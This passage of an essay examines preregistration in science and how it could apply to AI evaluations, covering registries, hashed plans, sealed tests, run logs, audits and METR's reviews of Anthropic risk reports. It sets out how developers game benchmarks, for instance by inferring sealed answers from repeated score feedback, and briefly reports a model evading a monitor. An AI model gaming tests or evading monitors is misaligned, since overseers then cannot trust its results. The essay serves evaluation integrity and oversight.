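Ofosu and Posner then compared 93 plans with the resulting papers. In 39% of them, the paper and its appendices left out at least one of the main hypotheses. The median paper omitted a quarter of all the planned hypotheses. Some papers tested hypotheses that weren't in the plan, which is fine if readers know this, but 82% of these papers didn't disclose it. Fourteen papers used a different statistical model from the one planned, and only one of them acknowledged the change. Journal editors may have asked for some of the cuts, but readers would be misled just as much.

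Psychology papers also depart from their preregistered plans without disclosing it, even when a journal has recognized them for preregistering. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked 27 studies that had received a preregistration badge from *Psychological Science*. Two followed their plans exactly, one disclosed every change, and the other 24 had at least one undisclosed change. In sports science, Bennett and colleagues found that of 134 preregistered papers with a hypothesis, 93 had either no hypothesis or a different one in the original plan.

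*A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* (Poole, Linden and colleagues, 2024) sampled 31 preregistered papers. Fourteen had plans with too little detail to assess, mostly because they came from clinical trial registries, which don't ask for an analysis plan. Of another 14 assessed in full, only four had followed the plan or disclosed every change. Both samples are small, but the failure rates are so high that a larger sample would probably still show serious problems.

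Economists also leave many planned results unreported for years. Hoces de la Guardia, Miguel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Publication Bias*, extracted the hypotheses from trials in the American Economic Association's registry and searched for the results eight or nine years later. On average, 58% of a trial's hypotheses had no available results. Of the available results, 64% were null, meaning the trial found no significant effect. Economists were evidently willing to report many null results, so a desire to hide them can't fully explain the missing results.

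### The case against preregistration

Preregistration can make weak research look sound. It shows when researchers made their plan, if anyone checks the date, but the plan may still use a bad questionnaire or a biased sample. Brodeur and colleagues believe that many economists give studies credit for being labeled "preregistered" without knowing whether a plan exists. Badges make this worse, because readers reasonably assume that the journal has checked something. Poole and colleagues note that journals awarded badges to studies that didn't meet the criteria, and that *Psychological Science*, the first journal to introduce badges, has since dropped them. As with late trial registration, readers can be worse off with an unchecked label than with none.

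Preregistration can also penalise good decisions. Suppose psychologists plan to compare average reaction times, then discover that faulty software recorded some of them as zero. Following the plan would give the wrong answer, so excluding the zeros is clearly right. But a suspicious reviewer may treat the exclusion like p-hacking because the psychologists decided on it after seeing the data. Claesen and colleagues accept that following a plan is not always desirable.

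Researchers are usually told that they may change anything in a preregistered plan as long as they disclose it, preferably reporting the planned analysis as well. Disclosure can still count against them in peer review. One researcher told Ofosu and Posner that some reviewers disliked seeing planned and unplanned hypotheses separated, while others suspected a cover-up when the paper presented them together. Researchers who expect such reactions have a reason not to disclose a good change.

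Detailed plans also take time to write. In a survey by Ofosu and Posner, 26% of researchers said they spent more than a month on a typical plan. *In Praise of Moderation* (Duflo, Banerjee and colleagues, 2020) argues that economists can usually get the main benefits by completing the basic fields of the registry, and that trying to cover every contingency takes an enormous amount of work. But 64% of those surveyed thought the time was well spent, and about eight in ten said that writing a plan had led them to improve the study.

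Critics also fear that researchers will stop looking for surprises. Only 15% in the survey said that a plan had prevented unexpected discoveries "quite a bit", though 48% said it had done so somewhat. Researchers can still explore their data and label the results as exploratory. The Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that registered reports are associated with greater research rigor* describes a comparison in which the research questions in registered reports were about as novel as those in ordinary papers.

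### Detail, checking and reward

The evidence is strongest for removing the reward for positive results. Registered reports have far fewer positive results than ordinary papers, the gap persists in a matched sample, and the choice of topics is unlikely to explain all of it. But reviewers of registered reports also approve the plan and compare it with the finished paper, so nobody knows how much of the gap comes from this review and how much from removing the reward. The Koestler registry doesn't promise publication, yet its studies reported far fewer successes than unregistered ones. Reviewing plans and posting all results may therefore help considerably without a journal's guarantee of publication, though one small registry in an unusual field can't establish that.

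The evidence that detail helps by itself is weaker. Brodeur and colleagues found no clear sign that trials with specific outcomes had less p-hacking than trials with vague ones. Detail may still be necessary for checking whether researchers followed their plan, because nobody can detect a departure from a plan to measure "health outcomes". But often nobody checks. In Ofosu and Posner's survey, only 39% of researchers said that a reviewer had ever mentioned their plan.

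Hoces de la Guardia and colleagues tested one kind of checking in a randomised experiment. They emailed researchers whose trials were missing results. One group received only encouragement and an empty form. A second received a form filled in with each planned hypothesis and the closest result the team could find, so that the gaps were obvious. A third received the same filled-in form and an offer of $1,500 or 30 hours of a research assistant's time.

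Encouragement alone had no effect on the number of results reported. The completed form raised the share of hypotheses with results by about six percentage points, and offering money or help had no additional effect. More researchers also explained why a result was missing, often because the intervention had failed or they had never collected the data. The new results were null about as often as the earlier ones, which suggests that many results had been missing because of neglect. However, researchers with something to hide could have ignored the email.

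Six points is a small gain when more than half the results are missing. But the team was writing to people about trials they had registered eight or nine years earlier, and could not require them to answer. A journal editor who sent the same form before accepting a paper would probably get many more replies.

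## Registering AI evaluations in advance

The economists could receive a list of their missing results because they had filed plans years earlier. AI evaluators could file plans too, but a plan protects readers only if its writers did not already know the results. That is much harder to ensure for an AI evaluation than for a clinical trial.

### How an AI run differs from a trial

A clinical trial takes years and has witnesses, including patients, hospital staff and an ethics committee. Researchers can tell if it was registered late because its start date is on record. An AI evaluation may take minutes on the developer's own computers, and the only record may be a log file that the developer can delete, so outsiders can't tell whether the developer ran it before or after registering the plan.

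Developers also constantly score successive versions of a model during training to see whether it is improving and to catch faults early. If every run needed a registered plan, the registry would fill with thousands of entries that nobody read. Registration therefore has to exempt some runs, which lets a developer look at a score before deciding whether the run was exempt.

The drug in a trial normally stays the same throughout, but AI models change until shortly before release, so a plan filed months ahead can't identify the exact version that the developer will test. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, an earlier proposal for statistical prediction, dealt with a similar problem by splitting the plan in two. Researchers complete the first part before training and don't have to commit to a type of model in it, because doing so could be needlessly restrictive.

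The most serious difference is that the data are always available. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) points out that preregistration works because the data don't exist when the researcher commits to the plan. But once a model exists, its developer can run any public benchmark privately, file a plan the next day and run the benchmark again.

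AI evaluators have some advantages over medical researchers. Their plan can include the program that will run the test, which leaves much less to interpretation. They can also repeat the whole study more easily. *Qistas* (2026), a registered protocol for testing the fairness of language models, requires two complete runs of every model and counts a hypothesis as supported only if both give a statistically significant result. If each run has a 5% chance of a false positive and the runs are independent, both will give one only 0.25% of the time. The real gain is smaller because both runs use the same questions, so an unrepresentative selection would affect both.

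Studies that randomly assign people to work with or without AI are closer to clinical trials, since they need participants, who then know the study took place. A provider may still update the model partway through. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends keeping the same version for the whole study.

### What evaluators would have to file

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a six-phase protocol for almost any AI evaluation. In the first three phases, the evaluators state their goals, choose and justify their methods, decide how to analyse the results and write a project plan. They file all of this in a time-stamped repository before they collect data. The other phases cover data collection, analysis and conclusions, ending with a report that explains every departure from the plan. The evaluators can publish the plan,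 show it only to selected reviewers or keep it private.

Evaluators run pilot tests after registration. If a pilot exposes a fault, they may adjust the plan as long as they document the change. For models still in development, Carro and colleagues suggest specifying at the start which tests will track progress and which will measure the finished model.

They also warn that the protocol does not suit very short timelines, or routine evaluations with standard methods and metrics. Those exceptions could cover much of what developers publish at a launch, when they report familiar benchmarks under time pressure and can easily drop a bad score. So far the protocol has been tried only on paper. Five of its six examples apply it to existing studies and the sixth is hypothetical, so the examples provide no evidence on whether filing a plan in advance changes what evaluators report.

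Vaccaro offers a stricter template, but only for behavioural experiments on AI agents, such as the anchoring simulation. Researchers using it give the exact model identifier ("gpt-4-0125-preview" instead of "GPT-4") and the date of access, because providers can change a model without changing its name. For an open-weight model, they give a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model file's contents. They give the prompts word for word and decide in advance on the settings, the number of retries and how to treat refused or garbled answers. If another model grades the answers, they also specify its version and prompt in advance.

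Researchers must also disclose how many prompts they tried in pilot tests, which models they used, and whether early results shaped the hypotheses. Vaccaro accepts that someone who tried fifteen prompts may have done nothing wrong, but readers need to know, because the fifteenth may have been chosen for producing the expected result. *LLJ Cards* (2026), guidance on using language models as graders, is more lenient, expecting full documentation of the final setup but not of every configuration tried. That saves a good deal of work, but readers can't see what else was tried. Automatically recording the number of configurations and their settings would be a reasonable compromise.

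If researchers need pilot results to finish the design, they can register a staged plan with the decision rules written in advance. In one of Vaccaro's examples, researchers lengthen the context by 500 tokens if pilot accuracy is below 20% and switch to harder questions if it is above 90%. Finally, they sign a statement that data collection has not begun. Vaccaro concedes that the signature can't guarantee this. But researchers who have already run the study would have to lie to hide it, instead of just not mentioning it.

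Thomas and colleagues propose a protocol that would remove the need to trust that signature. It is for researchers who use a language model as an instrument, for example to classify texts. The researcher tunes the method on current models, registers it with a rule for which future models qualify, and runs it on the first qualifying model released. Nobody can have tried the method on that model before registering, because the model didn't exist yet.

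They tested the idea with 11 configurations and 20 models on two tasks where the correct finding was known. In one, the models judged whether peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, and presumably none were. In the other, they judged which of two days in a food diary had fewer calories, and the later day had fewer about half the time. When a configuration produced a false finding with one model, it did not produce one with the next model in 73.9% of cases on the first task and 72.7% on the second. They registered the last stage of the experiment in advance, and six of the seven false findings disappeared in that stage.

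Luck could account for much of the 72.7%. A configuration counted as producing a false finding if the model picked the later day for at least 53% of about 100 pairs. A model choosing at random would do that 31% of the time, so after one lucky result the next model would fall short 69% of the time, even if the configurations had no effect. The protocol would still work in that case, because switching to a new model removes lucky results as well as tuned ones. But the figure is weak evidence about how often deliberate tuning carries over.

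A developer can use this approach by registering a plan before it trains the final version of its own model. This would give less protection against false findings, because the developer will already have tested earlier versions that closely resemble the final one. When Thomas and colleagues allowed only models from a single provider, at least half of the false findings still disappeared, but successive versions of one model are probably more alike than a provider's successive releases.

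### Is it worth registering a one-dollar experiment?

Vaccaro quotes an objection to preregistration that John Horton and two co-authors raised in 2023, writing about simulated economic experiments. They argued that preregistration helps with ordinary experiments because high fixed costs already discourage researchers from searching for a result. But they found it "hard to see what the benefit would be" when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds.

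Vaccaro replies that preregistration should be required because search is cheap. At Horton's prices, a developer could try all 1,440 configurations in the earlier example for $1,440 in 12 hours, and a reader who saw only the best one would not know about the rest. Vaccaro also points to meta-analysis, where researchers can reanalyse published studies as often as they like at almost no cost. Registries for that work, such as PROSPERO, are now widely endorsed.

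Vaccaro is right that a safeguard is more necessary when it is easy to search for a favorable result, but the reply doesn't establish that preregistration is sufficient. Preregistration is supposed to slow the search now that expense no longer does, yet a developer can finish searching before it files a plan. The comparison with meta-analysis doesn't establish sufficiency either, since a registry can be widely endorsed without preventing much. For registration to work when experiments are easy to run, the developer must still lack something it needs for the final run when it files the plan, such as the test questions or the finished model.

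Some AI evaluations also cost far more than a dollar. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $30,000 each, which limits the search for a favorable result even without a registry.

### Who registers evaluations now

The database that Reuel and colleagues audited has a field for a link to a preregistration, and it was empty for all 635 benchmarks. Nobody seems to have searched for these plans, however, and the project's two main data sources have no field for them. Had someone searched for a plan for each benchmark and found none, the true rate of preregistration would probably be below 0.5%. The only other field with a rate of 0.0% records whether a benchmark is still maintained, which also depends on someone volunteering the information. The preregistration link is also attached to the benchmark, whereas a developer's plan would concern its own test of a particular model.

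Some AI evaluations have been registered in advance. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark of what language models leave out of medical answers, has a plan on the Open Science Framework. *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM builds from it?* (2026) describes a registered experiment on two fixed model versions and reports that the results did not support the hypothesis. Carro and colleagues note that the UK AI Security Institute uses preregistration in its own work.

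Preregistration of AI evaluations is probably still very rare. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *Reproducibility*, write that AI research venues do not require it. The NeurIPS conference held workshops on preregistration in 2020 and 2021, but they attracted few submissions compared with the main conference.

Even a pass mark set in advance seems to be rare. *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims*, a funding appeal for a registration tool, examines 29 case studies from a Singapore testing programme that asks participants to publish their pass thresholds. A reader could work out the rule for passing in only three of them. The tool's founder did the count and has an interest in the result, so someone else should repeat it. The founder also admits that adoption of such tools is close to zero, although an applicant for funding would not want to report this.

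### Run first, register afterwards

The easiest way to cheat a registry is to run a benchmark, get a good score, then file a plan describing what was done and publish the old result as if it were new. A time stamp can't expose this because it shows when the plan was filed, not when the benchmark was run. Vaccaro's signed statement makes this kind of cheating fraud, but outsiders would struggle to prove it.

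Carro and colleagues rely on reviewer feedback to deter developers from running a test before they register the plan for it. If reviewers insist on changes to the plan, the earlier run no longer matches it and the developer has to run the test again. This is a strong deterrent in psychology, where new data can take months to collect. But an AI developer may be able to rerun the revised plan in an afternoon, and can privately try several versions while negotiating with the reviewers. The new run removes the luck in the old score, but the developer still keeps the gain from a well-chosen configuration.

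Fresh questions are a better safeguard. If an outsider writes them after the developer files its plan, or draws them from a large secret collection, the developer can't have already tested its model on them. But good questions are expensive to write, and the developer can still practise on similar public ones.

### Register many plans and publish one

Suppose a developer files a separate plan for each of 20 false claims, and each claim has a 5% chance of succeeding by luck. The chance that at least one succeeds is 64%. The two-run rule in *Qistas* would lower that chance to about 5% if the luck in the two runs were independent.

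A public list would reveal the other 19 plans. Each plan would appear immediately under the names of the developer and the model, and its contents would become public on a fixed date. The entry would stay open until the developer posted a result or explained why there was none. Carro and colleagues allow private plans, which defeats the purpose of the list. They note that researchers using the Open Science Framework can keep a plan hidden until they choose to release it.

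The main drawback of registration is that rivals would learn about a model before its launch, though a code name would help. Staff would also have to write up results that nobody at the company wants to publish. The developer could still close an embarrassing entry by blaming a technical fault. It could also avoid registering at all, unless its customers or a regulator refused to rely on unregistered results.

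### Write a vague plan

A plan to "measure coding ability on standard benchmarks" leaves almost every choice open. A registry could prevent this by accepting only plans that include working code. In *PROMPT* (2026), a protocol for testing the instructions given to medical AI, the researcher locks the prompts, test items, random seeds and decision rules before calling the model. A registry could automatically check that the code runs, with very little effort.

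The rule for choosing the model is harder to automate. Thomas and colleagues want it to be precise enough that a stranger could decide whether any new release qualifies. They found such a rule harder to write than it seems, because providers keep adding and retiring model families.

Evaluators sometimes can't settle every detail before registration. In *Qistas*, the scoring rules for one part of the test were unfinished. The evaluators may run that part and store the answers, but they may not score them until they have registered the rules in a dated amendment. This is much better than registering a vague rule, although they could still read the stored answers while writing the rules.

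If a developer publishes working code, other developers could train their models on the questions, and a test about weapons might reveal dangerous details. The developer can instead publish a hash of the plan and show the full version to a trusted reviewer. Even an exact plan can list fifty outcomes, so the registry should require developers to name one main outcome.

### Change the plan quietly

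A developer that has published the hash of its evaluation plan can't rewrite the plan unnoticed, because changing one character of the file changes the hash. Publishing a hash takes almost no effort. The PRML tool also gets a time stamp from an independent authority, so the developer can't backdate the file.

However, a hash hides the plan's contents, so a developer could file hashes of 20 plans and later reveal the most convenient one. Each hash therefore needs a public label with the model, the benchmark and the main outcome. A developer could also leave the plan unchanged but not follow it. The founder of PRML says the main remaining technical gap is linking the plan to evidence from the run.

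*IatroBench* shows how far an evaluation can depart from its registered plan. The researchers had registered that they would use no system prompt, but they added a short, generic one. They had planned to apply a structured scoring method to every response in the main phase, but applied it to only 245 of 3,600. They had also said they would exclude pilot data, yet the other 540 of the 785 scores they analysed came from a pilot. They also skipped a check they had promised. They disclosed all these changes in a table, so readers can decide how far to trust the results.

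If a run's log used the same format as the plan, a script could produce such a table in seconds, instead of the hours Goldacre's team spent on each clinical trial. But the script could compare only the logs the developer handed over.

### One evaluation from start to finish

Suppose a company wants to tell hospitals that its new model gives dangerous advice about drug doses in less than 1% of cases. It can test as much as it likes during development, but only one run will count towards the claim.

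| Stage | What the company does | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Tests any version in any configuration on practice questions, while the harness counts the runs | Nothing yet |
| Registration | Files the code, prompt, grading method, pass rule and publication date | A labelled hash of the plan and the number of development runs |
| Locking the model | Chooses the version it intends to release | A hash of the model's files |
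| Counted run | Tests the locked model once on 628 new questions | The result, whatever it is, with any departures from the plan |
| Another attempt | Retrains the model, files a new plan and gets new questions | The attempt number and all earlier results |

The company calculates the number of questions before the run, as Kaur recommends. By the earlier calculation, 299 independent questions with no dangerous answers would be enough to support the claim at 95% confidence. But a model that gives dangerous answers 0.1% of the time would fail that test about a quarter of the time, and a company that believed in its model would be tempted to rerun the test. With 628 questions and up to two dangerous answers allowed, the same model would pass 97% of the time. The evidence would be just as strong, because a model that gives dangerous answers 1% of the time would still pass only 5% of the time.

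The company also decides in advance how to handle faults. A script looks for missing and cut-off answers before anyone sees the grades. If more than 1% of answers are missing or cut off, the company repairs the harness, repeats the whole run and publishes both sets of results. Unlike the coding company in the earlier example, this one checks its logs whether the score is good or bad.

If the model fails, the company may improve it and try again. Over five attempts, a model whose rate stayed at 1% would have a 23% chance of passing at least once, so hospitals need to see the attempt number. The company could also set a stricter pass rule for later attempts.

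An outside body has clinicians write the 628 questions after the company has registered its plan and locked the model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a trial of secure computing environments that could keep such questions hidden from the developer even during the run. If a clinician needs half an hour to write and check each question, the set takes 314 hours. That is expensive for a small company, but it restores the friction that Horton and his co-authors found missing. Every further attempt at the counted run requires another 314 hours, even though development runs can still cost a dollar each.

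The company could still submit an unusually cautious version of its model for the counted run and sell the hospitals a different one. The hash would reveal the swap only if someone outside the company could check it against the model the hospitals use.

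## Outside checks, sealed tests and penalties

The hospitals in the last example need someone outside the company to check the model's hash. Outsiders can also rerun tests, keep the questions secret, hold the run logs or inspect the company from inside, and regulators can punish misleading statements. A developer can weaken each of these safeguards without lying.

| Safeguard | What it can detect | What it misses | How a developer could weaken it |
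|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party rerun | Lucky scores | Omitted benchmarks, searches for the best configuration | Decide which models outsiders may test before release |
| Sealed test with counted attempts | Training on the questions, repeated tries | Bad results on other tests | Enter only the tests that suit its model |
| Logs held by an outsider | Reruns, dropped benchmarks, abandoned configurations | Runs made outside the logging system | Explore elsewhere and log only the final run |
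| Audit | Gaps between internal and public evidence | Anything outside the auditor's scope or access | Choose the auditor, narrow the scope, redact the findings |
| Penalty for misleading statements | Nothing by itself | Selection that nobody has discovered | Word its claims vaguely |

### What a rerun can prove

Suppose a developer publishes the best of ten runs. With the typical noise of 1.5 points, the published score is about 2.3 points too high on average. An outsider then runs the same configuration once. Because that run is noisy too, the outsider flags only gaps above 3.5 points, a threshold that an honest developer with a single run would exceed 5% of the time. This test would catch the dishonest developer only about a quarter of the time.

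Rerunning several benchmarks is much more effective than repeating the same one many times. If the developer had published the best of ten runs on each of six independent benchmarks, one rerun of each would expose the pattern about 89% of the time. With only one benchmark, even an outsider who knew the model's true average would catch the developer only 40% of the time, because an honest developer can also have one lucky run.

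An outsider's rerun of an evaluation is useful to readers even when it proves nothing about the developer, because nobody picked the new score for being high. But a rerun with the developer's configuration also reproduces any gain from choosing that configuration well. If the outsider uses a different harness, the developer can blame the harness for the gap between the two scores, and is sometimes right.

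Anyone can test a model after its release, but outsiders need the developer's cooperation to test it earlier. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing. In December, a minister told Parliament in *USA*, a written question and answer (Reed and Elmore, 2026), that the institute continues to test the world's most capable models before deployment. Both statements can be true, since the minister did not claim that the institute tests every model. A developer that feared a bad result could also refuse testing, though Anthropic's refusal doesn't show that it feared one.

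### Sealed tests and counted attempts

A sealed test keeps its questions from the developer. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues recommend hiding the questions and answers but publishing what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. The SAT, an American university admissions test, works this way. NIST has also tested face recognition software on images that it often kept secret even after the test.

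Test questions are harder to keep secret from an AI developer than from a student. A student may remember a few questions, but when a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer receives every question in full and can store them all. Unless the evaluator runs the model in a secure environment, the questions may stay secret only until they are first used.

Scores can also reveal information about a sealed test's answers. Suppose a test has 500 yes/no questions, and the developer can submit answers as often as it likes but sees only the total score. It submits 101 sheets of random answers. About half score slightly above 50% by luck, and the developer reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, which puts them above it too. It then combines the sheets by taking the majority answer to each question. The combined sheet will score about 64%, although the developer has never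 seen a question. A developer that submitted models instead of answer sheets would learn more slowly, but it would still be fitting its model to the test whenever it kept a change because the score rose.

The test's owner should therefore publish the number of attempts beside the score. The owner could also reveal only whether the model passed, or replace the questions after a few attempts. The count has to cover everything the developer submits, because otherwise the developer could hide attempts by entering one model under several names. Even an accurate count leaves out any sealed tests that the developer chose not to enter.

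Truong and colleagues warn that some private companies that run benchmarks also sell services to the developers they rank, which could tempt them to design tests to suit their customers. Outsiders would struggle to notice this if the test's design were secret as well as its questions.

Secrecy might also help with the problem that developers would train for the core list of benchmarks. Truong and colleagues describe an economic model by Ederer and co-authors in which people know which tasks will count but not how much. Under some conditions, they spread their effort across the tasks instead of concentrating on one. The owner of a core list could likewise choose each benchmark's weight at random after developers had submitted their models. Unless the list were compulsory, though, a developer could still leave out the benchmarks on which it did badly.

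### Run logs that the developer cannot delete

To find unreported runs on public benchmarks, outsiders need a log that the developer can't edit. When a run starts, the harness could send the model's hash, the benchmark and the configuration to an outside body, then send the score at the end. Without the first record, a developer could stop a run that was going badly and leave no trace. Partial runs need records too, or a developer could try 100 of a benchmark's 500 questions first and log a full run only if the model did well.

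Such a log would show whether a developer had averaged only ten of its forty runs, or had tried fifteen configurations and published only the best. A developer could still hide runs by using a second copy of the harness with logging switched off.

Unlogged runs would do less damage if developers could publish scores only from logged runs and had to publish every logged run of the same model on the same benchmark. A developer that had privately run a test ten times could not publish its luckiest score. It would have to log a new run, though it could use the configuration that had scored best in private. It could also avoid logging any run of a benchmark on which its model did badly.

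The outside body could look for hidden runs by comparing the log with the developer's computing records. A $30,000 run of ARC-AGI-3 might be noticeable if repeated often enough, but a cheap question-and-answer test would be hard to detect among the costs of training. Developers would also worry about leaks, a risk they could reduce by sending a labelled hash of each record, as with a registered plan, and revealing the full record later.

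### What Audit Cards ask of auditors

An auditor with access to staff and internal documents may find runs that are missing from the log. But readers then have to judge the auditor. *Audit Cards* proposes a format for the information they need. Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, drew on 25 earlier works and asked auditors to report:

- who they are, including their expertise and background
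- what they evaluated
- how they evaluated it
- what access, time, money and computing power they had
- how they were chosen and paid
- whether anyone independent reviewed the work, and how to request corrections

Auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and the limits of their findings.

Staufer and colleagues graded 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, scoring each item from 0 to 2 for how fully it was covered. The average was 1.15 for methods but only 0.35 for access and resources, and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid. Only three reports got any credit for the last item, and developers wrote all three. The seven reports from outside evaluators (METR, Apollo Research and the British institute) all got zero on it, so readers couldn't tell from those reports whether the evaluator had a reason to please the company.

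A completed card would help readers spot an auditor with a conflict of interest or too little time, but it would help less if the auditor had investigated the wrong thing. For example, a developer can truthfully announce that independent experts audited its model even if nobody asked them to look for unreported runs.

An audit aimed at selective reporting could be fairly small. Suppose a company has published 100 scores and, for 10 of them, chose which of several runs to report. An auditor who picked 20 of the 100 at random and checked each against every related run would have a 90% chance of finding at least one of the ten. The auditor must choose the sample and be able to see all the runs. This audit would still miss benchmarks the company ran but never published, so the auditor would also need to sample internal runs and check whether they appear in the published report.

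### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks from its own models. The reviews cover risk rather than benchmark scores, but they show what an outsider can learn from internal evidence and how much of that evidence is made public.

In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative answer, and that the survey was too small and crude to show much about overall risk. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

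METR's October review reached a similar verdict on another topic. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (models pursuing goals their developers did not intend) was low as of July. But their main reason was that the models had limited abilities, not that Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Quoting only METR's agreement with the low rating would be accurate but would mislead readers about the evidence behind it.

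The reviewers had also read examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since details of how a model evaded a monitor could help someone do it again. But this kind of redaction is likely to make a company look better whatever the motive, because the facts about a safeguard that are most dangerous to publish are usually its weaknesses.

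The review was fairly light and relied only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had the right to redact or veto the review. It made no redactions, and Jurkovic and colleagues changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. But even an unused veto is a problem for readers, because they might never hear about a review that a company had blocked.

### More access and more redaction

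Anthropic changed its arrangements with METR in October. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR staff would get access similar to that of its own employees, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that six METR employees received company equipment and a workspace.

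METR had already begun a longer investigation of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a blog summary of the findings, the investigation took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

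METR's main estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9 times. An auditor can therefore choose which result to report too. METR reported the range, so readers can see how much the estimate depended on the analysis.

Readers can see much less of the evidence than METR could. According to the opening statement of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The new terms allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information, but they also allowed METR to disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. METR listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that something is missing, which is a real improvement over not being told, but they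 can't check METR's interpretation of it. This matters because METR thought much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR's access revealed a difference between what Anthropic had told the public and what it had written privately. In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

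The public sentence accurately described Anthropic's best estimate, but few readers would have guessed that the estimate was so close to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models, so the review may or may not have influenced the decision.

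### Are Anthropic's reasons for withholding evidence good enough?

Anthropic says it doesn't publish everything because some information could help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. It justified the November redactions on commercial grounds, adding that the information could accelerate other AI developers. Acceleration is also a safety concern. If faster AI development is dangerous, as Anthropic's chief executive has argued, publishing methods that speed it up could increase the danger.

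The argument is strongest for methods that a rival could copy, and much weaker for evidence that shows only how fast Anthropic is moving. Outsiders can't tell how much of the redacted material belongs in each group. It is also unclear which way Anthropic would want to bias the result, since rapid progress may alarm regulators but please investors.

The argument also justifies secrecy from rivals better than secrecy from public authorities. In November, Liam Byrne, who chairs a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. The company refused on 4 December. Its head of UK and Ireland accepted in White (2026), *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. Byrne replied the same day in a letter with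 the same title (Byrne, 2026), asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Every extra copy adds some risk of a leak, but Anthropic did not explain in its letter why a confidential copy would be unsafe.

Ajeya Cotra, who works on METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) for publishing as much of the evidence as possible. One reason she gives is that outsiders can then evaluate the evaluators, which makes it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator. The November report fell well short of that ideal because of Anthropic's redactions.

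Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) cites METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Anthropic's chief executive had compared embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks, but Gyges objects that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it.

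The objection about authority is hard to answer. The one about independence is weaker, because METR criticised Anthropic's evidence in May and October and revealed the redactions in November. Still, a company that disliked this treatment could choose a different auditor next time. An auditor that expects to lose its access after a harsh report has a reason to soften the report, even if the company isn't paying for it.

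Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to make the results useful now that companies have promised access to outsiders. METR's case suggests two remaining difficulties. Auditors who are allowed to see everything may not have time to look at it, and readers may not get to see what the auditors found. Access is still useful, since nobody outside Anthropic could have found the miscounted survey answer or the 1.97 without it.

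### What companies do with outside findings

Finding a problem doesn't guarantee that the developer will fix it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, collected 1,120 findings from 449 outside evaluation reports. Of these, 179 met its criteria for a significant risk. For 154 of the 179 (86%), the researchers found no public record of a specific and proportionate response by the developer, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model.

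The true share of ignored findings is probably lower, because a response counted only if the company documented it publicly and explicitly linked it to the finding. A developer that fixed a fault quietly, or announced the fix without crediting the evaluator, would appear to have done nothing. But readers can't use fixes they never hear about to judge whether a published safety claim still holds.

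Governments and other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings that the researchers could track, and only one case involved binding action. The Belfer Center recommends formal systems for access, response and follow-up, modelled on oversight in industries such as food, drugs and finance.

### Present duties and their penalties

Three sets of rules and promises now cover the largest developers. The EU code and California's law don't require them to publish every run, and neither do the reported terms of the White House accord.

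| Duty | Status | What developers must disclose | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Reported terms require outside auditors, but no list of runs | None reported |
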